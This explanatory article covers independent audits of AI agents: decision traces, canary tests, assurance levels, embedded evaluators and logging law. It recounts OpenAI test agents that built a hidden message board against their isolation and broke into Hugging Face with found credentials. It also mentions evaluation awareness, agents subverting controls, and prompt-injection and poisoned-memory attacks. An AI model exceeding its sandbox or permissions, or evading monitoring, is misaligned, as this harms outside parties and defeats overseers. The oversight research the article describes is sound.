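# Independent auditing of AI systems with decision traces and canary tests

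## What an outside audit of an AI system examines

An audit of an AI system is an examination of that system, against stated questions or standards, by people who did not build it and do not run it. The *operator* is the organisation that develops or runs the system and controls access to it. Outsiders routinely examine company accounts, consumer products and food supply chains. Their examinations of AI are much less rigorous, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They think outsiders are right to distrust companies that assess their own systems.

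Many of the systems auditors now examine are *agents*, AI systems that work in steps and use tools such as search, code or payment systems. An agent can act before anyone has checked its answer, so its mistakes may do more harm than a chatbot's. It also leaves many more records for an auditor to read. The auditor's two main kinds of evidence are these records of the agent's real work and its answers to test cases whose correct handling the auditor already knows.

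### A refund agent

Suppose an airline uses an AI agent to decide refund claims. When a passenger writes in, the agent looks up the booking, searches the refund rules, checks the flight records, and pays or refuses the claim. The 20,000 claims it decides each month fall into three groups.

| Kind of claim | Claims a month | Share decided wrongly | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 18,000 | 0.5% | 90 |
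| Several conditions | 1,800 | 10% | 180 |
| Rare and costly | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| All claims | 20,000 | 1.75% | 350 |

A routine claim might concern a cancelled flight on a simple return ticket. A claim with several conditions might involve a missed connection, a half-used ticket and a voucher. A rare and costly claim might involve a group booking on a partner airline that has gone bankrupt. Each of these types is a *stratum* (plural *strata*), a group of similar cases that auditors sample separately.

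The agent is right 98.25% of the time, but more than half of its 350 wrong decisions come from the 9% of claims with several conditions, and 80 come from the rare claims, which make up 1% of the total. In real life, neither the airline nor the auditor would know these rates at the start. This invented example fixes them so that we can compare what an audit method would find with the true rates.

### What happened, and how often

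Suppose the agent refuses a passenger €2,300 and the passenger complains. To find out what happened and why, the auditor starts with the *trace*, the ordered record of what a system received, did and produced in one run. The trace includes the system's written reasoning if the operator keeps it. This reasoning, which the model writes before it answers or acts, is called its *chain of thought*.

The auditor uses the trace and outside records, such as the booking database, to work out what information the agent had, what it did and what it decided. This is called *reconstruction*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this sort of work after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In the airline's case, the auditor might find that the agent searched for the refund rules, got last year's version, and refused the refund under a clause the airline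 had since withdrawn. The auditor can then do a *replay*, running the system again from a recorded point with the inputs unchanged or altered. If the agent pays the refund when the auditor swaps in the current rules, the old rules probably caused the refusal.

None of this gives the auditor an error rate. The refusal could be the only bad one that month or one of 350. Collecting more traces only partly solves this, even with full *coverage*, which is the share of the relevant activity that the auditor's records contain. A trace shows what the agent decided, but to calculate an error rate, somebody must also work out what it should have decided, claim by claim. The reader will make mistakes too. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless traces that a reader wrongly flags. At a rate of 2%, a reader who went through the month's 19,650 correct decisions would flag 393 of them, more than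 the number of real errors.

The auditor can use canary tests to learn how often the agent gets such cases right. A *canary case* is a test input whose correct outcome the auditor knows, submitted as if it were ordinary work. The disguise matters because of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. Here, a canary case would be a claim from an invented passenger with an invented booking, for which the rules plainly require a refund of €410. The set of these cases is the *canary suite*, and the *grader* is the person, program or model that decides whether an outcome passes.

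The pass rate can be used to estimate how the system performs on real claims only if the suite is a *representative sample*, meaning cases drawn so that results on them carry over to the system's real work with known error. An auditor who wrote 200 routine claims would expect about one failure and would learn nothing about the stratum where the agent is wrong two times in five.

Even an excellent canary suite cannot settle the complaint about the €2,300, because tests on invented passengers can't establish whether the airline wronged the passenger who complained. A pass doesn't reveal the agent's reasons either. An agent that refused every claim above €2,000, whatever the facts, would pass every canary case in which a claim that large should be refused.

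### Older methods, and other canaries

Auditors faced a similar problem when companies moved their bookkeeping onto computers. They could no longer follow an invoice from desk to desk, because the intermediate steps now happened inside a program. From the 1970s on, auditors and programmers built substitutes into the software. In one method, the auditor tagged selected transactions, and code at set points in the system copied each tagged record to a file, often with its values before and after the step. Auditors could read this file much as they would read a decision trace.

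Auditors also used the *integrated test facility*. They set up a fictitious entity in the company's live files, such as a branch, customer or employee, and sent dummy transactions to it through the programs that handled the real ones. They then compared the output with the correct results, which they had worked out beforehand. The usual alternative was to run prepared data through a copy of the program, but then the auditor had to trust that the copy matched the version in daily use.

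Testing in the live system meant that dummy entries could end up in the real accounts, and somebody had to reverse them or write code to filter them out. Canary claims create the same problem, because a successful one makes the airline pay a passenger who does not exist, and any special handling that prevents the payment may also reveal the test. A more important problem is that an agent built on a language model may decide the same claim differently on a second run, or when the passenger phrases it differently. A payroll program of 1975 normally gave the same output for the same input, so an auditor could learn a good deal from one dummy transaction for each rule. A single test of each rule is much weaker evidence about an agent.

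The word "canary" comes from the birds that miners carried to warn them of gas, and people who work on AI use it for three other things:

- A canary string is a unique run of characters that the makers of a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) put in its files. Developers can use it to filter the benchmark out of training data, and a model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on the files. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors mark their own test sets in this way.
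- A planted training example is a made-up secret, such as a false card number, that researchers insert into training data to measure how much a model memorises.
- A canary release gives a new version of some software to a small share of users, so that engineers can watch for trouble before everyone has it.

A canary case in an audit is most like a dummy transaction, because the auditor submits it to a finished system and already knows the right decision.

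### How much the auditor can see

What an auditor can do with either method depends on access. The public interface gives the least. Anyone can file a refund claim, so an outsider could submit canary cases without asking the airline, though its terms of use may not permit this. The outsider would get back a decision and a letter but no trace, and could not tell whether the airline had changed the agent between Monday's claims and Friday's. Anonymity is still an advantage, because an operator that does not know which claims are tests cannot treat them specially. Brundage and colleagues note that special treatment would undermine tests of a company's controls against abuse.

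For access beyond the public interface, they propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusions. They wrote the levels for developers of *frontier* AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The levels therefore don't cover companies that only deploy someone else's model, as the airline probably does. They can still be applied to such companies reasonably well, but the proposal includes a warning that an audit of one is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

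A limited-assurance audit (AAL-1) takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor queries several versions of the system through an API, reads the chain of thought, switches safety filters on and off, and relies on the company's statements for much of the rest. At the airline, this access would let the auditor run a canary suite and read the resulting traces. It would not show what happened to last month's real claims or prove that the tested version was the one deciding them.

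METR's (2026) evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1 is an example of work at about this level. METR relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. It also ran a few tests of its own, for which it had ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible.

An AAL-2 audit, which provides moderate assurance, takes months and relies mainly on direct evidence. The company provides samples of logs and records of past incidents and decisions, and it lets the auditor interview staff. The auditor repeats some of the company's tests and compares statistical signatures to check that the model under audit is the model in use. An auditor of the refund agent could now pull real claims from the logs and reconstruct them. The auditor must still assume that the unsampled parts resemble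 the sampled ones and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

At AAL-3, auditors have full access to the models' internals and can examine any area of concern over several years. AAL-4 audits are continuous and aim to catch deliberate deception, using unannounced inspections and logs that reveal tampering. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice and AAL-4 infeasible.

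On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, aiming to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. The team has six members, who get company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This access should help evaluators know what to ask for, which is very hard for outsiders, because someone working inside the company may learn that a record exists and then request it. But access doesn't make the tests good, and EconoTimes also reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside it.

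A month later came OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four outside assessors, each with its own subject:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. It can sample transcripts and monitoring records from that run.
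- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults in its models.
- Goodfire analyses the internals of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

These arrangements do not fit a single level. The six-week duration fits AAL-1, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists many past transcripts and OpenAI's safety case documents among the things its staff may read, and documents of that kind belong to AAL-2. Transluce also states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

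That matters because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but finds that the programme does not meet the promise, and thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers took a similar view of the whole programme.

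### Who controls the report

An auditor may see a great deal but be able to publish little of it. The publication terms also changed within weeks. When METR evaluated Mythos 5.1, it drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the result.

An October review of part of Anthropic's August risk report was still done under old terms that let the company veto publication or redact any part of the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions, and that they adjusted some wording after its comments but did not change their conclusions. There is no reason to doubt them, but a veto casts doubt on the published record as a whole, because readers see only the reviews that the company did not block.

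The arrangement for the six METR staff includes no veto, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic kept a right to redact and used it heavily in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

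METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly how large the gap in the evidence is. They still have to trust METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

OpenAI's terms are broadly similar but more restrictive in places. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce's staff will have access to at least one. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings, and Transluce can tell the public which access requests OpenAI turned down.

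Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, forbids redacting a finding only because it is unfavourable. It also bars Apollo from publishing what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report that. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the agreement.

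Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace, and METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 was also unpaid. Brundage and colleagues worry that the usual commercial model, in which a company picks and pays its own auditor, invites rubber-stamping, as happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. From AAL-3 upwards, they would require the money to come from another source.

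### Is this independence?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff for the job and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules that bind accountants.

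Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges finds the comparison badly wrong. That seems right about authority, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors the way an AI company can remove its evaluators.

Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced its terms. The lack of a veto is somewhat reassuring, and so is METR's conduct since then. METR opened its report by telling readers that the company had removed most of the best evidence, which an evaluator anxious to please would be unlikely to do. There is also a practical argument for looser rules. Few people have the skills for this work, and many of them have worked for AI companies or hold shares in one. If strict rules excluded them all, the public would have only the companies' own accounts. Brundage and colleagues accept some looser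 safeguards for this reason, provided that auditors justify and disclose them. Brundage's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

The remaining objection is that even an evaluator who takes no money needs the company to grant access next time. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this can create pressure to soften a finding. "Independent" alone therefore describes these arrangements rather poorly. A reader learns more from knowing who chose the questions, who could cut the text, who paid, and who can end the access.

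Illinois passed a statute in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. It is the first American state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). However, requiring annual audits does not by itself remove the pressure on an auditor who hopes to be hired again.

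## Rebuilding a decision from its records

An auditor with good access still has to know which records to ask for. Finance offers a useful example because firms already have to account for every order they place, and some now let AI agents place orders. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on trading agents and proposes a simple test of whether a reviewer can use the records alone to reconstruct a single decision, including the agent's inputs, the material it looked up, its tool calls, its output and any human intervention.

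Ren and colleagues deliberately restrict the reconstruction to records. An agent will readily explain a decision when asked, but its explanation may have little to do with what produced the decision, so they treat it as a claim to test.

### What a usable trace contains

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) divides an agent's log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts. During execution, the model writes something, calls a tool and gets a result, in a loop that may repeat thousands of times. The outputs are the final answer or action and any grading of it. Kirgis and colleagues meant this division for benchmark tests, but it also suits real work. The table applies it to the refund agent.

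| Part | What the trace should hold | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The passenger's message, and the full prompt as the model received it | Did the agent break its instructions or follow bad ones? |
| Inputs | Versions of the model and the prompt, with their settings | Is the agent that made this decision the one running today? |
| Inputs | Permissions: which tools the agent could use, and up to what amount | Did the agent exceed its authority? |
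| Inputs | Notes that the agent kept from earlier runs | Did something from another claim affect this one? |
| Execution | Each document the agent retrieved, with its version and the time | What information did the agent have when it decided? |
| Execution | Each tool call, with what went in and what came back | Did a tool return bad data, or did the agent misuse good data? |
| Execution | Approvals and overrides, with the name of the person | Did a human make or confirm the decision? |
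| Outputs | The final action, from the system that carried it out | Did the airline do what the agent decided? |
| Outputs | The grader's material, criteria and verdict, if there was a grader | Was the agent wrong, or was the grader? |

The full prompt can be hard to recover. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent's context comes from several places, and that the boundaries between them blur. At the airline, it might combine the passenger's message, the airline's template and instructions from the model's developer that the airline may never see. A good trace keeps both the user's original request and the prompt that reached the model, as *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) does in its framework for scoring agents. If the two differ in meaning, something changed the request on the way, such as an instruction that an attacker hid in an attachment.

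Nag and colleagues also show why a tool's result belongs in the trace beside the agent's answer. In their example, a fare tool returns $5,000 and the agent tells the customer $1,000. A reviewer needs both numbers to see that the agent misreported the tool's result, because the answer alone doesn't show whether the agent or the tool was at fault. Their traces could also include the correct values because they tested agents in simulated settings. A trace of real work doesn't include those values, so the auditor must get the correct fare from another source.

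Permissions need a separate record because putting a rule in a prompt does not enforce it. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment by Gong, Samawi and Medda with 36 attempts to get unauthorised financial actions past an agent. An unprotected agent accepted all 36, and an agent with the rules in its prompt still accepted 20. A third design, in which separate software checked each proposed action before issuing a one-time token for it, accepted none of the 36 and let through all 8 legitimate requests. The test was small and shows only that the mechanism works, but a system built this way also leaves evidence of what authorised each action, which a prompt does not.

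Most real refund decisions have no grader, though the airline might have a supervisor or a second model check some of them. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's work because grading goes wrong fairly often. A model grader may give different verdicts on the same answer, and a rigid matching rule can mark a correct answer wrong.

The rows of the table a reviewer needs depend on the question. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the execution steps may be enough to show what an agent can do. To decide whether it cheated, the reviewer also needs the complete instructions, because a shortcut that is cheating under one set of instructions may be acceptable under another.

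### The steps

With these records, an auditor can rebuild a decision in six steps:

1. Choose the exact decision to explain.
2. Gather records from every component that took part in it.
3. Put the records in time order.
4. Link each action to the information it used.
5. Compare the resulting account with records from outside the agent, such as a payment ledger.
6. Mark every gap and every inference.

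The order in which an auditor examines the evidence matters mainly at the start, because one who begins with the agent's explanation and then looks for records that fit it will usually find some.

### A disputed refusal

The passenger who complained about the €2,300 had fallen ill and missed a flight on 17 February. On 9 March she sent the airline a medical certificate and asked for her fare back. The agent refused.

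A good first question is why the agent refused claim 58213 on 9 March, given the information it had that morning. Asking why the passenger was treated unfairly is a worse start, because it assumes that the treatment was unfair. The date matters because refund rules change, and an auditor who reads only today's rules may judge the agent by rules that did not exist when it decided.

The auditor needs more than the agent's own log, which shows that the agent searched the refund rules but not which version of the page came back. Only the search service recorded that. She also collects records from the web form, the booking database and the email service. When she sorts the records by time, the refusal letter appears to have gone out an hour before the claim arrived, because the email service records times in UTC and the other systems use local time. After she corrects the times, the log is as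 follows.

| Entry | Local time | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | Web form | Claim 58213 for €2,300: illness, certificate attached |
| 2 | 10:02:14 | Agent software | Run starts: model version 4.1, prompt version 31 |
| 3 | 10:02:19 | Booking database | Flight on 17 February, fare €2,300, ticket unused |
| 4 | 10:02:25 | Policy search | Query "illness refund deadline"; result: page 118, version 5 |
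| 5 | 10:02:31 | Model's reasoning | "Certificate arrived 20 days after the flight. The limit is 14 days." |
| 6 | 10:02:33 | Agent software | Decision: refuse. Reason code: late certificate |
| 7 | 10:02:40 | Email service | Refusal letter to the passenger |

The agent needed the two dates and a deadline to refuse the claim as late. The dates are in entries 1 and 3. The auditor looks up page 118 in the airline's document archive to find the deadline. Version 5 gives passengers 14 days to send a certificate, but version 6, which replaced it on 1 January, gives them 60. The certificate came after 20 days, so it was on time under the rules in force and the refusal was wrong.

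The old page probably caused the refusal, but nothing in the log establishes this directly. Entry 4 shows that the search returned the page, and entry 5 shows that the model then wrote down a 14-day limit. The limit could have come from elsewhere, so the auditor reads version 31 of the prompt and finds no deadline in it. The model may also have learned the old rules in training if they were on the airline's public website, which is harder to rule out. Ren and colleagues raise the same problem with trading agents, which can act on knowledge that nobody gave them in the run. A replay with version 6 in place of version 5 would help to separate these explanations.

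The auditor next checks the payment ledger, which the agent cannot write to. It contains no refund of the fare, so the airline did act on the refusal. It does contain a payment of €180 to the passenger on 11 March, because a separate program automatically returns the airport taxes on unused tickets. The airline therefore still owes her €2,120, not €2,300. The auditor could not have learned this from the agent's log or the complaint.

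In the last step, the auditor finds no log entry for a supervisor's approval, which the airline's procedures require for any refusal above €2,000. Perhaps nobody reviewed the claim, or a supervisor approved the refusal in another system that the auditor has not seen. The missing entry is a good reason to ask the airline, but it does not prove that the review never happened.

| Finding | Status | Basis |
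|---|---|---|
| The search returned version 5 of the page | Recorded | Search log |
| Version 6, with a 60-day limit, was in force | Recorded | Document archive |
| The airline did not refund the fare | Recorded outside the agent | Payment ledger |
| The agent gave a 14-day limit as its reason | Recorded, but only as a statement | Model's reasoning and reason code |
| The old page caused the refusal | Inferred | Version 5 contains the limit and the prompt does not |
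| The search tool was using an outdated index | Inferred | The index was last updated on 12 December |
| A supervisor reviewed the refusal | Unknown | No entry found |

Ren and colleagues suggest marking each link between two records as observed, declared or inferred. In this case, the link between the search and the old page is observed, the model's appeal to a 14-day limit is declared, and the claim that the page caused the refusal is inferred. The labels are most useful when somebody summarises the audit for the airline's board, because "the agent probably relied on an old page" easily becomes "the agent relied on an old page".

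The auditor can also use the fault to find other passengers it affected. Suppose she searches the logs for every other run since 1 January that received version 5 of the page, and finds 41. In 12 of them the agent refused a passenger whose certificate had arrived between 15 and 60 days after the flight, and none of those passengers complained. The airline probably owes them money too, though the auditor would have to check each claim for other reasons to refuse it. The other 29 claims would have had the same outcome under either version.

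### A mistake that waits in memory

The refund agent read the wrong page and refused the claim within ten seconds. When an agent keeps notes between runs, days can pass between a bad input and the decision it affects. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with their own invented example. On Day 1, a trading agent reads an altered headline saying that analysts have upgraded Nvidia, and saves a note that the company's outlook is positive. The agent buys 2,000 shares on Day 3 and orders 1,000 more on Day 5. On Day 9, a loss leads the firm to review the trades.

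Their record of the Day 5 order contains:

- the headline, with its source and time of arrival
- the stored belief, with a link back to the headline
- the model version, prompt template and settings in force that day
- the agent's stated reason and its stated confidence of 90%
- the order itself, a check against a limit of 3,000 shares, and the approval of the head of the desk
- the broker's confirmation that only 800 of the 1,000 shares were bought
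- the result of running the decision again on the same inputs.

The reason and the confidence are the only details here that depend on the agent's own account. Without the stored belief, the Day 5 order would look like an ordinary purchase with a plausible reason, and the reviewer could not trace it to the headline. With it, she can trace the order to the headline and find that the original news feed never carried it. She can also see that both share purchases relied on the belief and that a bond trade on Day 4 did not. The broker's records also correct the agent's belief that it held 3,000 shares, since the firm had only 2,800.

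Ren and colleagues rank evidence roughly by how independent it is of the agent. Outside confirmation, such as a broker's statement, comes first and the agent's own account comes last, with internal logs, repeated runs and inspection of the model in between. This is a sensible default, but independent evidence may not be relevant to the question being asked. The broker's statement is the best evidence of what the agent bought, but it doesn't show why. The link from the order to the stored belief shows only that the belief was in the material the model received, and it may have made no difference to the decision.

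Ren and colleagues checked whether studies of trading agents recorded five things: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link from each order to the intent behind it, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. No study recorded more than three. Reasoning and time-stamped inputs were the most common of the records they looked for, while human interventions and outside records were among the rarest.

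These results are provisional because one person did the coding, often from summaries of the studies. The studies also describe research prototypes, and a bank may keep much better records of an agent that trades the bank's own money. Still, an auditor would be unwise to assume that an agent built on published designs comes with an adequate trace.

### When several agents share the task

Suppose the airline replaces its agent with four. One summarises the claim, one looks up the rules, one decides and one pays. The rules agent finds the outdated page and reports that certificates are due within 14 days. The deciding agent correctly applies the rule it received and refuses the claim. An auditor who examined only the deciding agent's trace would conclude that the refusal was right.

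The auditor now needs the messages between the agents as well as each agent's trace. These messages often leave out information. If the rules agent passes on the deadline but not the version number of the page, the deciding agent cannot tell that the page is old, and the auditor can connect the refusal to the page only by matching times and claim numbers. Ren and colleagues therefore propose recording each message with links to the information behind it and to any task that one agent delegated to another.

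A firm can collect these records in one place. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose a layer of software between the agents and everything they interact with. Data requests, tool calls, delegations and requests for human approval would pass through this layer, which would apply the firm's rules and produce the audit records. This seems better than relying on each agent to log its own work, because an agent could keep a step out of the records only by bypassing the layer. When one agent sends a message to another, however, the layer would record only the message, not how the receiving agent interpreted it.

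The auditor also has to know which agent did what, and on whose authority. That is difficult if all four agents share one account on the booking system, because the database then attributes every query to the same user. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of priorities for AI safety research, includes traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026).

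Finding where a decision went wrong can be hard even with a full set of messages. Ren and colleagues cite a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, on which the best automated method named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%. Those figures date from 2025, and current models may well do better. But some of the difficulty would remain with any method, because more than one agent can contribute to a failure. In the airline's case, the rules agent fetched an old page and the deciding agent did not check how old it was. Either agent could have prevented the refusal, so a report that names one "responsible agent" would leave out half of the explanation.

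### What the law requires operators to keep

The most general logging rules are in the European Union's AI Act. They apply to "high-risk" systems, mainly those used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring or credit scoring, and those that serve as safety components of certain regulated products. The Act distinguishes a system's *provider*, which develops it or has it developed, from its *deployer*, which uses it. An airline that built its own agent would be both.

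Three articles matter most to an auditor:

- Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It gives a specific minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database that the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.
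- Article 19, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, makes providers keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other law provides otherwise, in particular data protection law.
- Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for deployers.

The biometric list is useful, but it covers only the input data behind matches, not the data behind searches that found nothing. An auditor therefore could not use the minimum log to study the people whom the system failed to recognise. For all other high-risk systems, the Act does not specify exactly which fields to log.

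None of these duties applies yet. They begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Many guides give 2 August 2026 as the starting date, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The amendment didn't change the text of the three articles, but it does affect when they apply. For some regulated products, the European Commission may limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 where product law already gives equivalent protection. A system already in use when the duties begin will fall under them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It isn't obvious whether replacing the model inside an agent,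 which operators often do, would count as a significant change.

The amendment also gave the Commission's AI Office the power to order a company to retain any data the office needs to check compliance. This power mainly covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. It would not normally cover an airline that builds an agent on another company's model.

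The airline would probably be exempt from the logging duties as well, because the list of high-risk uses does not include deciding refund claims. It does not include algorithmic trading either, as Ren and colleagues note. In the United States, brokers that keep electronic records must either use storage that cannot be overwritten or keep an audit trail from which they can recreate a changed or deleted record. But this rule covers the firm's books, not the agent's internal trace. American bank regulators replaced their model risk guidance in April 2026, and the new version does not cover AI agents.

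Ren and colleagues find that neither the European nor the American rule settles whether a firm must keep an agent's prompts, retrieved documents, memory changes and reasoning as records. An operator could therefore satisfy the law and still be unable to say which version of a page its agent had read. The six-month minimum can also run out before anyone complains. If the passenger had complained in October about the March refusal, the airline could already have deleted the trace without breaking even the rules for high-risk systems. An auditor who wants better records will usually have to get the operator to agree to keep them before anything goes wrong.

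Keeping every trace in full forever would create a privacy problem, since the trace of this refusal includes a medical certificate. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends versioned traces with personal data removed where necessary. The airline could delete the passenger's name and the certificate itself, and still rebuild this refusal from the claim number, the dates, the prompt and the version of each page. If it deleted the claim number too, the auditor could no longer match the trace to the payment ledger.

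## Checking that the records are complete and genuine

The auditor who rebuilt the €2,300 refusal assumed that the airline had given her every relevant log and that the entries were true. Either assumption can fail without the other. If the airline hands over only 19,000 of the month's 20,000 traces, she will miss whatever went wrong in the other 1,000, even if every entry she has is accurate. She could also receive all 20,000 and still blame the wrong page because the search tool recorded the wrong version number in each.

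To check that the traces are complete, the auditor has to start with outside records, such as payments in the ledger or letters in the email service, and look for the trace behind each one. To check that the traces are true, she works in the other direction, picking entries from the traces and looking for the payments. Financial auditors also work in both directions, because an invoice that nobody entered in the books can't turn up in a sample taken from the books.

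Neither check is possible if the airline supplies 200 traces of its own choosing. A dishonest airline could leave out the bad refusals, or run those claims again under the correct rules and present the new traces as the originals. Even an honest selection can mislead, because people can search only for signs of trouble they already know about. For example, an engineer who searches the logs for refusals that mention a certificate could miss the claims in which the agent overlooked the certificate, since those traces may never mention it.

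Operators also lose records without noticing. In November 2025, OpenAI split up one of its services and failed to set a variable that one of the new parts needed to publish audit logs. As OpenAI explained on its status page, events went missing until February 2026, when customers complained. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alarm for a drop in the number of events. These logs covered changes to customers' accounts, such as new users and keys, not the work of agents. OpenAI rebuilt some entries from other data but could not recover who had made each change.

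An auditor can look for this kind of loss with fairly little effort. A missing number shows a gap if the airline numbers its runs in sequence, and so does a day with 700 claims but only 500 traces. She should also ask which entries are originals, because a rebuilt entry can look just like one the system wrote at the time.

### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

The best public example of outsiders dealing with these problems is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits for the investigation.

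OpenAI had been running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into software through one particular flaw. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but the agents found they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

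The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries. Many of these were fragments of files, and the investigators sorted the entries into more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each of which recorded one agent's actions and reasoning. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the investigators could work out which agent had learned what from which other agent. In outline, they reconstructed the following events:

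- On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task started the board and asked for help.
- On 10 July, another agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them.
- On 11 July, agents got Hugging Face's servers to disclose data and later to run commands. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in.
- Early on 12 July, many of the runs ended at the same moment. The investigators don't know why.
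- On 13 July, the agents lost their access to Hugging Face.

The investigators needed both sources, because the messages were hard to understand without the transcripts of the agents that exchanged them, and a single transcript could not show how a discovery spread. They also had to leave most of the reading to AI models that made mistakes, so the details of this account are somewhat uncertain.

### Measuring what was missing

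On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, and then about 200 more when the investigators asked for a broader set. It had assembled them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This is a sensible way to find attackers but a poor way to learn what share of the agents attacked, because attackers will be heavily over-represented in the set. The investigators also couldn't tell from the search how many attackers it had missed.

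They used the message board to find out. The board held messages from agents whether or not OpenAI had supplied those agents' transcripts, so it could serve as an outside source for testing the set. On the second visit, METR and Redwood's team ran the test as follows:

1. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, leaving out files.
2. They judged from the context which messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face. There were 15.
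3. They searched the roughly 285 transcripts for the agent that had written each of the 15.
4. They found the author of 3.

This suggests a coverage of 20%, but an estimate from 15 messages is very rough. We can calculate how rough with the exact binomial interval, which treats each message as an independent draw with the same chance of having its author in the set. The lower limit L and the upper limit U of the 95% interval are the solutions to two equations:

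- P(3 or more authors found out of 15, if coverage is L) = 0.025
- P(3 or fewer authors found out of 15, if coverage is U) = 0.025

The solutions are L = 4.3% and U = 48.1%. The sample therefore couldn't show whether the set held a tenth or a third of the relevant activity.

This small sample could still show that the set was far from complete. If the transcripts had covered 90% of the activity, the chance of finding three or fewer of the 15 authors would have been less than one in a billion. An auditor who only needs to know whether the records are nearly complete can often rule that out with a very small sample.

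However, the calculation assumes that the search finds every author in the set. OpenAI later searched more carefully for the same 15 messages and found 6 of the authors in the same transcripts, including three who had seemed to be missing. With 6 out of 15, the interval runs from 16% to 68%, so the sample no longer shows that the set held less than half of the activity. It still rules out anything close to full coverage, since a set with 90% coverage would give a result this low only about three times in a million.

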